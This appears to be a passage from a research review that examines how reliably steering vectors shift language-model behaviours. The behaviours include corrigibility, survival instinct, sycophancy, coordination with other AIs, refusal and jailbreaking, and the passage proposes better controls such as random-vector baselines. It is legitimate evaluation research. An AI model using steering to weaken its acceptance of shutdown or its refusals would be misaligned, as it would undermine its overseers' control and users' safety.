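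Only the corrigibility, hallucination and survival instinct vectors shift the multiple-choice and free-text results in the expected direction both when added and when subtracted. The refusal vector changed the probability of the refusing answer from 0.42 to 0.89 but left the free-text ratings unchanged. The sycophancy vector raised the free-text ratings but lowered the multiple-choice probability whether it was added or subtracted. Any disturbance that pushes a fairly confident answer towards 50% could lower the probability in both cases. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, but these figures don't support the claim that the vectors consistently steer all seven behaviours on multiple-choice questions. The label "survival instinct" is also misleading, because in the printed examples adding the vector makes the model accept being switched off.

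### Whether the pair differences agree

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of offset consistency to contrast vectors in an earlier paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, with each set about one behaviour. For each set, they built a vector from 250 pairs and calculated its cosine with each pair's difference. They then added the vector to the model's activations, with a multiplier of 1, on 500 new questions.

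Sets with higher average cosines had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which the vector lowered the score of the matching answer. This happened on about a third of the questions across all sets, and on 3% to 50% in individual sets. In the six least steerable sets, many pair differences were spread widely or even at right angles to the vector. How well the hidden states for the two kinds of answer separate along the vector also predicted steering success.

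Agreement and success are therefore correlated here, unlike in the static vectors that Fournier and colleagues compared, where Numberbatch had the most consistent offsets but mediocre accuracy. The evidence is limited to correlations across behaviours in one model, and the training and test questions came from the same sets. As with word offsets, comparing each pair's difference with the mean difference also makes agreement look higher than it is. If 250 differences of equal length have an average cosine of 0.25 with one another, their average cosine with the mean is 0.50.

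Braun notes that the agreement measure depends on how one pairs the prompts, although the vector does not. Neither the thesis nor the paper compares the true pairs with shuffled ones, but that control would show little. Prompts from different questions differ in subject matter as well as in the answer, so the true pairs would easily have higher agreement. A difference between two groups is not a flaw in itself, because a behaviour is a property of a whole group of texts, whereas a relation joins particular words. The risk is that the groups differ in something besides the behaviour.

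Braun and colleagues also built the vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which varied in whether they included the answer, an instruction or five examples. Vectors for the same behaviour worked about equally well, although the cosines between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Several different vectors can therefore steer the same behaviour, and a vector's direction depends partly on the format of the prompts.

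### Random vectors and plain prompts

Linzen's baselines for word vectors omitted part of the analogy question. For contrast vectors, two natural counterparts to the Only-b baseline are a random vector of the same length and a prompt that asks for the behaviour.

Turner and colleagues tried random vectors with the same norm at each position as "Anger" minus "Calm". At a multiplier of 1, the random vector did not visibly change the text. At ten times that norm, the output shifted noticeably but stayed coherent. The random vector changed next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did, which they take as a sign that the anger vector is more targeted. This is reasonable but incomplete, because they did not count how many continuations became angry with the random vector. Random numbers may also be too easy a control, since a vector made from a string of random letters, rescaled to the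 same norm, disrupted the text.

They also tested parts of the difference. In their printed example, adding the state for "Love" without subtracting another prompt did little, so the subtraction matters, as it did when 3CosAdd beat Linzen's Ignore-a. They then added the difference between the static token vectors of "Anger" and "Calm", the closest equivalent of king − man, at layer 20. This made the text slightly angrier at most, whereas adding the difference between the hidden states at layer 20 had a strong effect. The first 20 layers therefore seem to contribute most of the effect, but the static difference may have been too short, since hidden states are much shorter in the earliest layers.

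To compare the vector with plain prompting, Turner and colleagues put the word "weddings" before each sentence and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On wedding-related text, perplexity was 0.890 times the unmodified model's with the prompt and 0.875 times with the vector. On unrelated text, the ratios were 1.132 with the prompt and 0.994 with the vector. The vector was more selective, but a single word is a weak prompt. In their test of turning negative film reviews positive, the prompting baseline succeeded 36.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% for the unsteered model.

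Panickssery and colleagues wrote a short system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) for each behaviour. The table gives the average probability of the matching answer in Llama 2 13B Chat, with a multiplier of 1 for the vector.

| Behaviour | Neither | Prompt only | Vector only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
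| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Myopic reward | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The vector beat the prompt for four behaviours and lost for three, so a sentence or two of instruction was competitive with a vector averaged over hundreds of examples. Using both worked best for five behaviours, so the vector evidently adds something that the prompt does not, at least in this format. Panickssery and her co-authors concede that better prompts might narrow the gap. They did not test random vectors.

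Such comparisons can depend on how much effort goes into each method. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, reported that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split hidden states into many separate features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebutted this in *Steering LLMs?*. With a supervised procedure for choosing and labelling the features, sparse autoencoders came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a form of retraining that needs little compute.

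### Answer letters and wording

A word offset could unintentionally capture word frequency, and a contrast vector could similarly capture the format of the questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, examined this on 40 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They measured the lead of the matching answer at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line and took its slope as the steerability. A negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

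Slopes varied widely between questions about the same behaviour, and in several datasets almost half were negative. Much of this variation depended on the format of the answers. Tan and her co-authors had balanced the training data so that the matching answer was equally often A and B, and equally often "Yes" and "No" in the datasets that used those words. The vectors still worked better when the matching answer had a particular letter or word. The preferred letter differed between datasets, while "Yes" was generally easier to steer towards than "No". These factors explained a large part of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

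Averages can hide such a bias. Suppose a vector raises the matching answer by 0.5 because of the behaviour and also raises answer B by 0.8 relative to A, whatever B says. The matching answer gains 1.3 when it is B and loses 0.3 when it is A. The average effect is 0.5, but the vector lowers the matching answer on half of the questions.

The letters can also hide real agreement between pairs. Suppose each pair difference has a shared behaviour component of length 1, an individual component of length 1 and a letter component of length 2 whose sign depends on which letter matches. Two pairs then have a cosine of 0.83 if their matching letters are the same and −0.50 if they differ. The average is 0.17, compared with 0.50 without the letters. Balancing removes the letter component from the average vector but not from the individual pairs, so low agreement may partly reflect the test format.

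Tan and colleagues also changed the system or user prompt to encourage or discourage the behaviour. Vectors that worked well in the original setting usually still worked, but less well on average, especially in Qwen. They carried over better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in the two settings. This is a problem in practice, because people want vectors for behaviours the model does not already show. Work in 2025 and 2026 investigated the unreliability further. Braun and colleagues again found that steering moved answers the wrong way on about a third of questions, and linked the failures to disagreement between pairs, but they used the same Llama model and the same kind of question.

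None of these studies controls for token frequency. Contrastive activation addition limits the problem because the two prompts in a pair differ by only one letter, but activation addition compares prompts with different words. The wedding vector made "bride" about five times as likely, but it also raised the probability of "OG" and "08". Of the ten tokens with the largest increases, these two were the least likely under the unmodified model. Turner and colleagues suspect that the model stores them in directions that overlap with weddings. A vector that favours unlikely tokens in general would also raise them, and two tokens are too few to tell which explanation is right.

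### Adding two behaviours at once

If contrast vectors add like word-vector offsets, the sum of two should produce both behaviours. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) uses such a sum as a baseline. It adds the average differences for all the wanted behaviours at layer 10, each multiplied by 3.0, a value that worked well for single behaviours on a small validation set. This does not account for interactions between the vectors.

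The interaction can be large. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise and an expert tone at one layer, and 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic tone. If all the vectors have length 1, adding the concise and expert vectors together moves the activation only 0.55 along each direction, while adding the casual and empathetic vectors moves it 1.46 along each. *ORBIT* also found that the vectors' lengths differ greatly, and that which one is longest depends on the layer. If the expert vector is three times as long as the concise one, adding both moves the activation −0.35 along the concise direction, which makes the text less concise than with no steering. Larger multipliers can restore the full movement along both directions, but they also lengthen the sum, from 1.05 to 1.91 for two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of −0.45.

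Tests of summed vectors disagree:

- *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) combined two vectors in two models and used the same setting and judge as in the extraction of the vectors, so a change of task cannot explain the results. Every method reduced the expression of the traits by at least 15%. Many outputs were somewhat incoherent, and one trait often dominated the other.
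- *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) found that sums work reliably after separate tuning of the layer and strength for each attribute. It covered four models from two families, and the attributes were language, jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training) and conciseness.
- *SYNC* (2026) describes a 2024 study by van der Weij and colleagues that merged vectors in eight ways at a single layer. Adding each vector at a different layer worked better.

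The advice about layers is contradictory. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* attributes incoherent text to spreading the vectors over several layers. Its best compromise was to rescale the vectors to equal length and add them both at layer 20, but one trait was still stronger than the other. The choice of attributes may explain part of the disagreement about whether adding vectors works, since language and conciseness are largely unrelated, whereas pairs of personality traits can overlap or conflict. Some of the eight merging methods are also more similar than their names suggest. For example, the mean of two vectors is half their sum, so the two methods are equivalent if the multiplier can be chosen freely.

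If trait expression drops when a second vector is added, the two behaviours may conflict, but any second vector might disturb the model enough to weaken the effect of the first. Replacing the second vector with a random one of the same length would show how much of the drop comes from the disturbance alone.

### Which checks researchers run

Researchers routinely compare a steered model with the unsteered one, search for the best layer and try several multipliers. They often also test for side effects. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, found that the average probability of correct answers on a general knowledge test was 0.63 without steering and 0.57 to 0.65 with it. Researchers run the checks that came out of the word-vector debate much less regularly.

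| Check on word vectors | Counterpart for contrast vectors | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of offsets | Agreement between pair differences | Braun and colleagues, one model |
| Only-b | Random vector of equal length | Turner and colleagues, without a score for the behaviour |
| Only-b | Plain prompt | Turner and colleagues; Panickssery and colleagues |
| Ignore-a | One prompt without its opposite | Turner and colleagues, a printed example |
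| Add-opposite | Negative multiplier | Panickssery and colleagues; Tan and colleagues |
| Unrestricted scoring | Free text instead of two answers | Turner and colleagues; Panickssery and colleagues |
| Shuffled pairs | Separate scores for each letter and wording | Tan and colleagues |
| Word frequency | Prompts with matched token frequencies | None of these four |

The missing random-vector control would be easy to add. For each behaviour, a researcher could test three vectors of the same length at the same layer: the behaviour's own contrast vector, a random vector, and a contrast vector from an unrelated behaviour with the same question format. The unrelated vector is the stricter control because it includes the effects of the multiple-choice format, such as those of the answer letters. The researcher could score all three on the same questions and on free text, and report the share of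 questions on which each vector shifts the answer the wrong way. This would show how much of the effect is specific to the behaviour.
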